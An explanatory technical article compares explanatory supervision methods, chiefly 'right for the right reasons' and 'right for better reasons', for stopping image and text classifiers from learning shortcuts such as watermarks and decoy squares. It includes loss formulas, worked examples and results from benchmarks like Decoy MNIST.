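# Explanatory supervision methods compared: what annotations they need and how well they protect models from shortcuts

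## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of supervising explanations

Explanatory supervision is a family of methods for training machine-learning models, mostly image and text classifiers, on annotations as well as the usual labels, such as "horse". The annotations mark which parts of the input the model's explanation should or should not highlight. These methods aim to keep the model from relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. Other names for shortcuts are confounders, spurious signals and decoys. Relying on them is also known as "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse from around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.

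Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task as well as the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to an input that the people who set the task consider irrelevant, however strong the correlation is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, both in nature and in the dataset, so the background is a good predictor, but it is irrelevant to anyone who wants the model to recognise the bird. The same background would be relevant to someone who wanted to classify habitats. Other spurious correlations exist only in the dataset because of how it was collected. If all the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature,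 for example, the signature would predict "waterbird" only in that dataset.

Ordinary training has no information about this distinction. It adjusts the model to reduce errors on the labels, and a rule based on the background may reduce them just as well as a rule based on the bird. The survey gives several reasons why models often learn the shortcut even when relevant features are available. For example, the shortcut may be easier to learn, or the relevant features may be noisier, which makes the shortcut the better predictor on the training data. In either case, training needs information beyond the labels to teach the model that water is not part of a bird.

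### The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

A real case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers used as a standard test of object recognition. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches in one long vector and passes it to a linear classifier. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that do not. The network led by about 25 percentage points on sheep, but the two were almost level on horses, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. Anyone relying on the test scores would have concluded that the older model was good at recognising horses.

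Bach and colleagues then computed how much each pixel had contributed to the score. The contributions lay on the horse for the network, but nearly all of them lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner for the Fisher vector model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found such a tag on about one-fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting it out of horse images significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision and left the network's virtually unchanged. Adding it to a correctly classified picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These two interventions are better evidence than the heat maps because they test directly how changing the input affects the output, without relying on the explanation method being right.

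The tag entered the dataset by accident. The VOC images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The test images had the watermark too, so the test score did not suffer.

The model also relied on cues other than the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heat maps for the horse class, they found four recurring patterns: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait-format pictures, and the tag in landscape-format pictures. The same clustering method showed that the deep network used a shortcut too, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye.

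### What an explainer produces

An explainer is a method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. The result is usually a heat map over the pixels for an image, or a weight on each word for a text. Four explainers recur in work on explanatory supervision.

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A large value at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the output. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, point out a weakness: far from the boundary between two classes the gradient can be close to zero, even at pixels that a person would call important. It describes how the output varies nearby, which is not quite the same as what produced the output. (Several papers abbreviate it "IG", which elsewhere usually stands for a different method, integrated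 gradients.)

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard design for images. It sums the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by the gradient of the class score. The resulting map is coarse and must be enlarged to the size of the image.

LIME treats the model as a black box. It perturbs the input many times, for example by blanking out patches of an image, and records the model's prediction each time. It then fits a simple model to these predictions and uses the simple model's weights as the scores.

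Influence functions estimate how the model or its predictions would change if a training example were changed or absent. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) says they approximate this effect without retraining but require inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. On their own, they score training examples rather than pixels, so to produce a map over the input, a method has to combine them with a derivative with respect to the input.

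Explanatory supervision recomputes explanations throughout training, so speed matters more than it would for a person inspecting a few heat maps. Ross and colleagues timed one explanation of a 784-pixel digit image at 1.54 seconds for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for the input gradient. They used unoptimised code on a laptop and offer the figures only as a sense of scale. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 training images would take more than 25 hours with LIME and under three seconds with input gradients.

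### The training objective

Most of the methods share one form. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big)$$

Here $X$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for their correct labels, and $f_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$, typically cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct label low probability. The explainer computes the explanation $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ from the current model, and $\text{expl}_X$ is the annotator's feedback on it. The right-reasons loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ compares the two. The weight of $L_{\text{exp}}$ relative to $L_{\text{pred}}$ is $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary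 training.

The explanation in the second term depends on the model's parameters, $\theta$. Training lowers the right-reasons loss by changing these parameters, which changes the model itself as well as its heat map. Ross and colleagues hope that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, forcing them to agree with what people know will make the model's behaviour agree too. Much of the later dispute about these methods is over whether the explanations are faithful.

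The annotation is usually an annotation mask, a map of zeros and ones over the input. In penalty methods, a one marks a pixel that the model should not use, and training lowers the explanation's weight on those pixels. The best-known penalty method, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), penalises input gradients in the marked regions. In reward methods, a one marks a pixel that the model should use, and training raises the explanation's weight on those pixels. Friedrich and colleagues think that people generally find it easier to name a wrong reason than to outline all the right ones. However, neither kind of mask can replace the other, because a model penalised for one wrong reason may switch to another, and a model rewarded for attending to the right region may keep using the shortcut as well.

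### The interactive loop

Few existing datasets come with masks, so someone has to supply them. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) collects them from a person while the model is being trained. It extends active learning, in which the model selects unlabelled examples for a person to label. Friedrich and colleagues divide the XIL loop into four steps.

1. **Select.** The procedure takes an example from the pool that lacks annotations, at random, by hand, or by a rule such as "the one the model is least certain about".
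2. **Explain.** The model predicts a label, an explainer produces an explanation, and the person sees both.
3. **Obtain feedback.** The person corrects the label if it is wrong, and marks parts of the explanation that are wrong.
4. **Revise.** The example joins the annotated set with its corrections, and the model trains again.

The loop stops when the interaction budget runs out or the model is good enough. The second step sets XIL apart from active learning. Correcting labels can only help where the prediction is wrong, and a model with a shortcut is usually right on its training data. A person who saw only the Fisher vector model's correct answer, "horse", would have had nothing to correct.

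Teso and colleagues illustrate the loop with a picture of a husky that a model classifies as a wolf because the wolves in its training data mostly stood in snow. The explanation highlights the snow, and the person supplies the right label and marks the snow as irrelevant. To revise the model, the system can use this mask in the right-reasons loss or to make counterexamples, which are copies of the picture in which the snow has random values and the label is still "husky". CAIPI, the original XIL system, used counterexamples, which work with any model and any explainer because they need no extra term in the loss.

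Experiments often leave out the interaction with a person. In their standard comparison, Friedrich and colleagues gave every training image a mask from the start and applied the right-reasons loss from the first epoch. This setup compares loss functions fairly, but it does not measure what a person would notice or mark.

### Decoy MNIST and the unconfounded test set

Such experiments are easy to run when the researchers have planted the shortcut themselves. The standard example is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They put a 4×4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's pixel value is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 comes with a white square (255) and a 9 with a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. A model can therefore reach high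 training accuracy by reading the shade of the square, but that rule does not help on the test set. Because the position of each square is recorded, the mask for a penalty method can mark exactly those 16 pixels out of 784. For a reward method, Friedrich and colleagues mark the digit instead.

Decoy Fashion-MNIST adds the same squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The task is harder, so the square helps a model more during training.

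The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models trained with labels only. The 2017 figures are from Ross and colleagues, who used a small fully connected network, and the 2022 figures are from Friedrich and colleagues, who used a simple convolutional network.

| Dataset and model | Training accuracy with squares | Test accuracy with random shades | Test accuracy on the version without squares |
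|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, fully connected network (2017) | 99.6 | 55 | 96 |
| Decoy MNIST, convolutional network (2022) | 99.9 | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| Decoy Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network (2022) | 99.5 | 58.3 | 89.1 |

The plain models all lose a lot of accuracy, but none falls to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so they must also have learned something about the digits and clothes. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the decoy rule not being especially simple and the real task not being especially hard. The same planted shortcut lowered one network's accuracy by 41 points and the other's by about 20. The damage therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, and a method's gain over "the plain model" in one paper is not comparable with its gain in another.

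A test set of this kind, in which the shortcut is absent or no longer related to the label, is called an unconfounded test set. Researchers can make one by randomising the shortcut, as here, or by leaving out every image that contains it. Accuracy on such a set is the basic measure of success for explanatory supervision because, while the shortcut still predicts the label, a model that uses it can score as well as one that does not. Once that link is removed, the model that uses the shortcut loses roughly the accuracy it gained from it, while the other model keeps its accuracy.

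Ordinary validation accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut that is present throughout the data, because the part that developers set aside to choose between models and settings contains it too. On Decoy MNIST, images held out from the training set would still have squares that give away the digit, so the plain model would score very well on them. It might even score better than a model that ignores the squares, since the network of Ross and colleagues reached 99.6% training accuracy with the squares and 98% on the original digits. Choosing a model or a value of $\lambda$ by validation accuracy would then favour the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the prediction loss and the right-reasons loss are roughly equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger $\lambda$ outweighed the labels and reduced the model to guessing.

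Researchers can build an unconfounded test set only if they already know the shortcut to remove, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. A second shortcut that nobody has noticed will remain in both the training and test data and inflate both scores, as the copyright tag did in PASCAL VOC. Partly for this reason, Friedrich and colleagues also report a wrong-reason score, which is the share of the marked wrong region that an explanation highlights. This score also covers only the regions that somebody has marked.

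## Right for the right reasons: penalising input gradients

RRR is a simple instance of the training objective above. Its explainer is the input gradient, and its annotation is a mask marking the features that the model should not use. Ross and colleagues designed it for any differentiable model, meaning one where a computer can calculate how the output changes with the inputs and parameters. These include neural networks and logistic regression, which is small enough to work through by hand.

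### The loss function

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, $D$ features and $K$ classes. On example $n$, the model gives class $k$ the probability $\hat y_{nk}$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The annotator supplies a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. An entry $A_{nd}=1$ means that feature $d$ should be irrelevant to the prediction on example $n$. RRR minimises

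$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2}+\;\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2,\qquad s_n=\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ on example $n$, and $s_n$ is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. The second is the right-reasons loss, which sums the squared gradients of $s_n$ with respect to the marked features. Its weight $\lambda_1$ is the $\lambda$ of the general objective. The third term is weight decay, a standard way to keep the parameters small. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

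A row of zeros in $A$ switches the penalty off for that example, so an annotator can leave most examples unmarked. If every entry is one, the penalty shrinks the gradient everywhere. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this is close to "double backpropagation", which Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced in 1992 to improve generalisation. RRR's new step was to apply the penalty selectively.

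The mask can differ between examples. Ross and colleagues preferred this to a single list of irrelevant features because many features in a nonlinear model matter only in particular examples. They penalised the marked features rather than deleting them because people draw masks imprecisely, and a model can still use a wrongly marked feature if it improves the fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty.

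Ross and colleagues penalise gradients only on irrelevant features, where the target is always zero. They decided against also enlarging the gradient on relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Far from the boundary between two classes, a small change to the input should not alter the prediction, so even a highly relevant feature should have a small gradient there.

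### A two-feature example

Take a logistic model with two features, weights $(1, 2)$ and no intercept. Feature 2 is the shortcut, so the mask is $(0, 1)$. For the input $(0.197, 1)$ with label 1, the score is $1\times0.197+2\times1=2.197$, which gives label 1 a probability of $p=0.9$ and label 0 a probability of 0.1. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to feature 2 is $(1-p)\cdot2$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\cdot2$. Their sum is

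$$(1-2p)\cdot 2=(1-1.8)\cdot2=-1.6$$

Squaring this gives a penalty of 2.56, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. The gradient on feature 1 is $-0.8$, but it adds nothing to the penalty because the mask has a zero there.

For the same model, the table shows the effect of using the summed log probabilities. It compares three possible gradients on feature 2 as the model's confidence changes, while the feature's weight stays at 2.

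| Probability of label 1, $p$ | Gradient of $p$ | Gradient of $\log p$ | Gradient of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ | RRR penalty before $\lambda_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −1.60 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 3.84 |

A model that has learned a shortcut is usually confident on its training data. At $p=0.99$, the gradients of the probability and of the predicted class's log probability are both close to zero, so penalising either would hardly affect the model. The gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes, however, is close to its maximum. Summing the plain probabilities would not work, because they always add up to 1 and the gradient of their sum is zero.

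Ross and colleagues penalise the input gradients of log probabilities summed over classes, mainly for empirical reasons. Log probabilities performed best in practice, and summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. They suggest that the predicted-class version may suffer from discontinuities near the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches, but they found the two versions comparable overall.

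Training can lower the penalty by reducing the weight on feature 2, as intended, but the top row of the table shows that it can also do so by making the model less confident. At $p=0.5$ the factor $1-2p$ is zero, so the penalty is zero too, even though the weight on the shortcut is still 2. For example, the input $(-2, 1)$ has a score of 0 and no penalty, although the probability is more sensitive to feature 2 there than at any other level of confidence.

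This also holds with more than two classes. If $z_k$ is the score that the network computes for class $k$ before turning the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, then for each feature $d$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_k \;=\; K\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}-\sum_k \hat y_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The bracket is the unweighted average of the score gradients minus their average weighted by the predicted probabilities. When the model predicts the same probability for every class, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

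Some later papers define the penalty differently. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2023) and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) both write RRR with the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the summed log probabilities. The zero at $p=0.5$ in the 2017 loss may therefore not occur in other versions of RRR.

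### Setting the strength of the penalty

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ when the validation data contain the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues choose it by matching the sizes of the two loss terms. They argue that this balance steers training towards solutions that fit the labels without violating the mask. When they tested a range of $\lambda_1$ values, test accuracy was highest where the two terms started at similar sizes.

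In the logistic example, the prediction loss is $-\log 0.9=0.105$ and the unweighted penalty is 2.56, so the two terms are equal when $\lambda_1\approx0.041$. At that value, the prediction loss pushes the weight on feature 2, the shortcut, up with a strength of 0.10, and the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. For feature 1, the relevant feature, the upward push is 0.020 and the downward push is 0.009. The next training step therefore lowers the weight on the shortcut and raises the weight on the relevant feature.

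The penalty affects the weight on feature 1, even though the mask is zero there, because reducing that weight would also make the model less confident. With $\lambda_1=1$ the penalty would dominate for both features and both weights would fall, which is consistent with the model's collapse to guessing at very large values of $\lambda_1$.

The right value of $\lambda_1$ depends heavily on the model and the data. Most of the 2017 experiments used $\lambda_1=1000$, which made the two loss terms similar in size. The value probably had to be so large partly because an untrained network gives all classes roughly equal probability, which makes the unweighted penalty close to zero.

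### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested RRR on three datasets with known decision rules, using a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

**Toy Color** consists of 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. Either rule alone classifies every image, but the plain network always learned the corner rule, however the researchers initialised it. When they masked the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule.

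To follow the switch, "Right for the Right Reasons" counted where the largest gradient components fell on 1,000 test images. Nearly all of them lay in the corners or in the top-middle pixels. As the penalty grew stronger or covered more examples, they shifted gradually from the corners to the top-middle pixels, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of settings.

A complete switch required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when the researchers made sure that every training batch included annotated images. The likely reason is that many random batches would include none. The figures imply a dataset of about 20,000 images, so a random batch of 256 would contain on average fewer than one of 50 annotated images, and roughly half the training steps would have no penalty. Anyone with few masks can include annotated images in every batch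 with almost no extra effort.

In Toy Color, masks also affected how much data the network needed. With every pixel masked except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since four corners can match in 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24. Removing an easy shortcut can therefore leave a model with too little data to learn the harder rule.

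**Iris-Cancer** is a table of 100 examples. Each row joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 features from a breast-cancer dataset, and the researchers matched flower species to cancer class so that the flower measurements alone reveal the class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the plain network averaged 92% accuracy on the test set. Accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test examples. When those four columns were masked during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without the flower measurements. Each test set has only about 33 examples, and the 11-point drop represents fewer than four of them, so the average over many splits is much more reliable than any single run.

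Results on this dataset also support using input gradients as the explainer. The drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the flower measurements, and the input gradients identified them. LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data, and changing its perturbation strategy did not help. Ross and colleagues think a table of continuous values may be an especially bad case for LIME, which works best when it can blank out a few meaningful chunks of the input.

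On **Decoy MNIST**, the researchers masked the grey square in every training image, and test accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, the same as the network achieved on ordinary MNIST. Later work has reproduced the gain, but not always the full recovery. When Ghitu and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2025, RRR raised average accuracy across groups of test images from 63.9% to 92.2%, and the best of their own variants reached 97.0%.

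These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted the shortcut or the competing rule themselves, and in the two tests of accuracy on altered data, the masks were exact and covered every training example. The 2017 paper also used newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, but only to compare explainers and try out the procedure described next, so it did not test masks on text.

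### Looking for other explanations without masks

Sometimes nobody knows which features are wrong, or marking them would cost too much. For these cases Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which generates the masks from the models themselves. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as off limits, trains a new model under that mask, and repeats:

$$A_0=0,\qquad \theta_i=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,X,y,A_i),\qquad A_{i+1}=A_i\cup M_c\!\left[f_X|\theta_i\right]$$

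Here $f_X|\theta_i$ stands for the input gradients of model $i$ on the training set, and $M_c$ marks every component that is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. The researchers often used $c=0.67$, which tended to mark 2–5% of the components. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. A domain expert then compares the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

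On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top-row rule. The third had no good rule left, so it did no better than guessing. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied on the flowers, while later ones had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary MNIST, although some models relied on the grey squares again by the last round. Results were weaker on the newsgroup posts. The most important words changed from round to round and mostly still made sense, but test accuracy was unstable.

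The procedure saves a great deal of annotation, because the expert judges a handful of models instead of marking thousands of images. The expert's judgement is still essential, because selecting by validation accuracy would pick the first Decoy MNIST model, which is the wrong one.

The procedure can also miss rules. Ross and his coauthors wrote in 2017 that once the explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered the space of possible models. In his thesis a year later, Ross weakened this to "may have" and gave a counterexample. Suppose two features are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone is enough to separate the classes, but the first network usually draws a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The next mask then covers both features, so the penalty on later models is uniform and does nothing to make them differ from one another.

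Ross trained the models at the same time and added a penalty for every pair whose input gradients point in similar or opposite directions, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. In the two-feature example, this produced one model for each feature. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) develops the idea and shows that making two models' input gradients perpendicular is equivalent to making their outputs statistically independent under very small random changes to the input.

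### Limits

The gradient is a linear approximation to the model at one point, and Ross and colleagues call it a first-order explanation. They regard it as necessarily faithful to the model, despite its weakness far from the decision boundary. This is true of the model's behaviour very close to the input.

RRR computes the gradient only at the training examples, which Ghitu and colleagues see as its main flaw. In a strongly nonlinear model, the gradient on a masked feature can be small at a training example and large a short distance away, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the model has stopped using the shortcut. They argue that RRR needs heavy weight decay to make up for this, because smaller parameters give a smoother model. But weight decay does not use the mask, and it also makes relevant features harder to learn. Their alternative penalises the largest gradient within a set range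 of changes to the masked features. RBR also tries to improve on RRR, by multiplying the input gradient by an influence-function term.

Training is also slow. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so updating the parameters requires second-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues measured speed and memory use on batches of 16 images of 224×224 pixels. With VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, RRR cut the speed from 12.1 to 2.6 training steps per second and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. With ResNet-18, another common network, it cut the speed from 38.5 to 12.5 steps per second and raised memory use by a smaller amount.

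The last limit is that the mask can be hard to specify. Ross and colleagues note that this happens, and that the gradient is also hard to interpret, when single features mean nothing to a person, as with individual pixels or the components of a word vector. A grey square or a copyright tag is easy to mark because it occupies a fixed set of pixels. In his thesis, Ross retells an apocryphal story about an army network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Almost every pixel in those photographs, including those showing the tank, would carry information about the weather, so a mask that covered the shortcut would also cover the tank.

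## Right for better reasons: penalising influence functions

The input gradient in RRR shows how a model's output would change if the input changed and the model stayed the same. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) wanted explanations to reflect training as well, so in *Right for Better Reasons* they used influence functions, which estimate how the model itself would have changed if a pixel in a training image had been different. Their method, RBR, multiplies the input gradient by a term derived from an influence function and penalises the product in the marked regions.

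### From the influence function to the loss

Let $z$ be a training example with input $x$, $z_{\text{test}}$ a test example, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters and $L$ the prediction loss on one example. The influence on the test example of changing $x$ is

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})^{T}=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

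The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The mixed derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is a matrix with a row for each parameter and a column for each input feature. Each entry gives the change in that parameter's training gradient when the feature changes slightly. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, turns these changes into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if the model were refitted. The same change in gradient moves the parameters further where the loss is flatter. The remaining factor converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

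Shao and colleagues simplify this considerably. They drop the test example, because the test set is not available during training. They also replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which has no effect when multiplied, because they mainly want to know which change to a training example would alter the model update most. Finally, they sum the mixed derivative. They do not spell out what the sum runs over, but the loss needs one number per input feature, which implies a sum over the parameters:

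$$m_{nd}=\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L(z_n,\theta)}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_i}$$

This saves a lot of computation. Their network for Decoy MNIST had hidden layers of only 10 and 5 units and about 8,000 parameters in total. Its Hessian would still have more than 60 million entries, whereas $m$ has 784 numbers for each image.

With $g_{nd}$ for RRR's input gradient, the derivative of the summed log probabilities, the RBR loss is

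$$\frac1N\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,m_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2\;+\;\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The three terms are the prediction loss, the right-reasons loss and weight decay, as in RRR. If $m_{nd}$ were 1 everywhere, the right-reasons loss would be the RRR penalty.

### What remains of the influence function

Without the Hessian, the mixed derivative describes a single training step and no longer estimates where the parameters would end up after retraining. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by a small multiple of $-\nabla_\theta L$, so the mixed derivative shows how that step would change if a pixel changed. The input gradient doesn't contain this information, but the full influence function provides much more.

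The two-feature logistic model from the previous section makes the rest of the simplification easy to follow. Its weights are $w=(1,2)$, feature 2 is the shortcut, and the input $(0.197, 1)$ has label 1 and probability $p=0.9$. For an example with label 1, the mixed derivative for feature $d$ and weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_d\,\partial w_i}=(1-p)\big(p\,w_d\,x_i-\delta_{id}\big)$$

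where $\delta_{id}$ is 1 if $i=d$ and 0 otherwise. For feature 2, this gives 0.035 for the first weight and 0.080 for the second, so $m=0.115$. The input gradient is $-1.6$, and the squared product is about 0.034, compared with an RRR penalty of 2.56.

The factor $1-p$ makes the mixed derivative small when the model is confident and correct. In the table, the weights and the shortcut's value stay fixed, while feature 1 changes to vary the model's confidence.

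| Probability of the correct label | Input gradient $g$ | Summed mixed derivative $m$ | RRR penalty before $\lambda$ | RBR penalty before $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.60 | 0.115 | 2.56 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | −1.96 | 0.061 | 3.84 | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | −2.00 | 0.011 | 3.98 | 0.0005 |

RBR's penalty almost disappears on confident predictions, where RRR's is strongest. It is also zero at $p=0.5$, like RRR's, because it contains the same input gradient.

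Zhang and colleagues describe both methods as pushing the input gradient in the marked region to zero. But RBR's penalty can also be satisfied when $m$ is zero, because the product is then zero too. In the example, lowering the weight on the shortcut from 2 to about 1.07 makes the two parts of $m$ cancel. The penalty on that example is then zero, although the model still gives the shortcut slightly more weight than the relevant feature. Other examples would cancel at other weights, so the penalty is harder to satisfy this way on a varied dataset.

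The sum over parameters also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose someone records feature 1 in units ten times smaller, so that its value becomes 1.97 and its weight 0.1. The predictions and the input gradient on the shortcut stay the same, but $m$ for the shortcut rises from 0.115 to 0.435, and the RBR penalty becomes 14 times larger. The full influence function would not have this problem, because the Hessian changes with the units and compensates.

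### Why $\lambda$ needs a different scale

In the logistic example, the RBR penalty equals the prediction loss at $\lambda\approx3.1$, 75 times the value for RRR. In a real network the ratio can be larger or smaller, because confident, correct predictions shrink $m$, while summing over thousands or millions of parameters can enlarge it.

Shao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by comparing the sizes of the two losses, except in the robustness test, where they used grid search. The table shows their values alongside two later choices for Decoy MNIST.

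| Experiment | $\lambda$ for RRR | $\lambda$ for RBR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, every pixel masked (2021) | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Toy Color, every pixel masked (2021) | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 |
| Toy Color, one rule masked (2021) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Toy Color with an added patch (2021) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, horses and dogs (2021) | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Plant images (2021) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Decoy MNIST (2021) | 10 | 0.001 |
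| Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues | 10 | 100,000 |
| Decoy MNIST, Zhang and colleagues | 0.001 | 10,000 |

On Decoy MNIST alone, RBR's $\lambda$ ranges across papers from 10,000 times smaller than RRR's to 10 million times larger. The networks differed, and so may the details of the losses, such as whether the code averages or sums over examples. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper may therefore not suit another, and anyone using RBR has to search a very wide range. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 1 to a billion for RBR and from a billionth to 1 for RRR. The search matters because Friedrich and colleagues had trouble training RBR when the two losses differed greatly.

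### Masks with three values

RRR masks contain zeros and ones. RBR masks can also contain −1, which Shao and colleagues intended for features the model should use. They write that the loss discourages the use of features marked 1, encourages the use of those marked −1 and does not apply to the rest.

The printed loss does not do this. The mask value is inside the square, so the sign disappears:

$$(-1\cdot m_{nd}\,g_{nd})^2=(1\cdot m_{nd}\,g_{nd})^2$$

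In the logistic example, the penalty is 0.034 whether a feature is marked as a right reason or a wrong one.

This could affect the two most realistic experiments in the 2021 paper. In the PASCAL VOC and plant images, annotators marked the irrelevant region with ones, and every other pixel was −1. The printed loss would penalise all these pixels equally, so the mask would have no effect. The paper gives no link to its code, so the actual calculation may have been different. The Toy Color masks avoid the problem because they contain only zeros and ones.

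Moving the mask outside the square would keep the sign, but a −1 would then turn the penalty into a reward with no upper limit, and training could keep lowering the loss by making $m$ or $g$ larger on features marked −1. Friedrich and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on RBR, later wrote the loss with only zeros and ones. In that form, RBR is a pure penalty method and needs the same masks as RRR.

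### Tests against RRR on small images

Shao and colleagues first tested adversarial robustness, a model's ability to stay accurate when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause errors. They trained a network with six hidden layers on MNIST and on Toy Color, with every pixel masked. As the alterations grew, the RBR model lost very little accuracy, while the RRR model and the plain model lost a lot.

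However, Shao and colleagues modified the standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. They replaced the gradient of the loss with the influence function. RBR trains the model to keep a closely related quantity small, which may have made the attack weaker against the RBR model. An attack using the ordinary gradient would have been a fairer test. The experiment also doesn't measure protection against shortcuts, because every pixel was masked.

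To test shortcuts, "Right for better reasons" returned to the two rules in Toy Color and masked one rule at a time. Both methods moved the network to the other rule. On 25 randomly chosen test images, the RRR models' explanations sometimes missed the right rule or showed only part of it, while the RBR models' explanations looked more complete. But each method's maps were drawn with its own explainer, so the difference could lie in the explainers rather than in what the models had learned. On Decoy MNIST, the paper used both explainers on every model and judged the two methods about equally good at moving attention from the squares to the digits.

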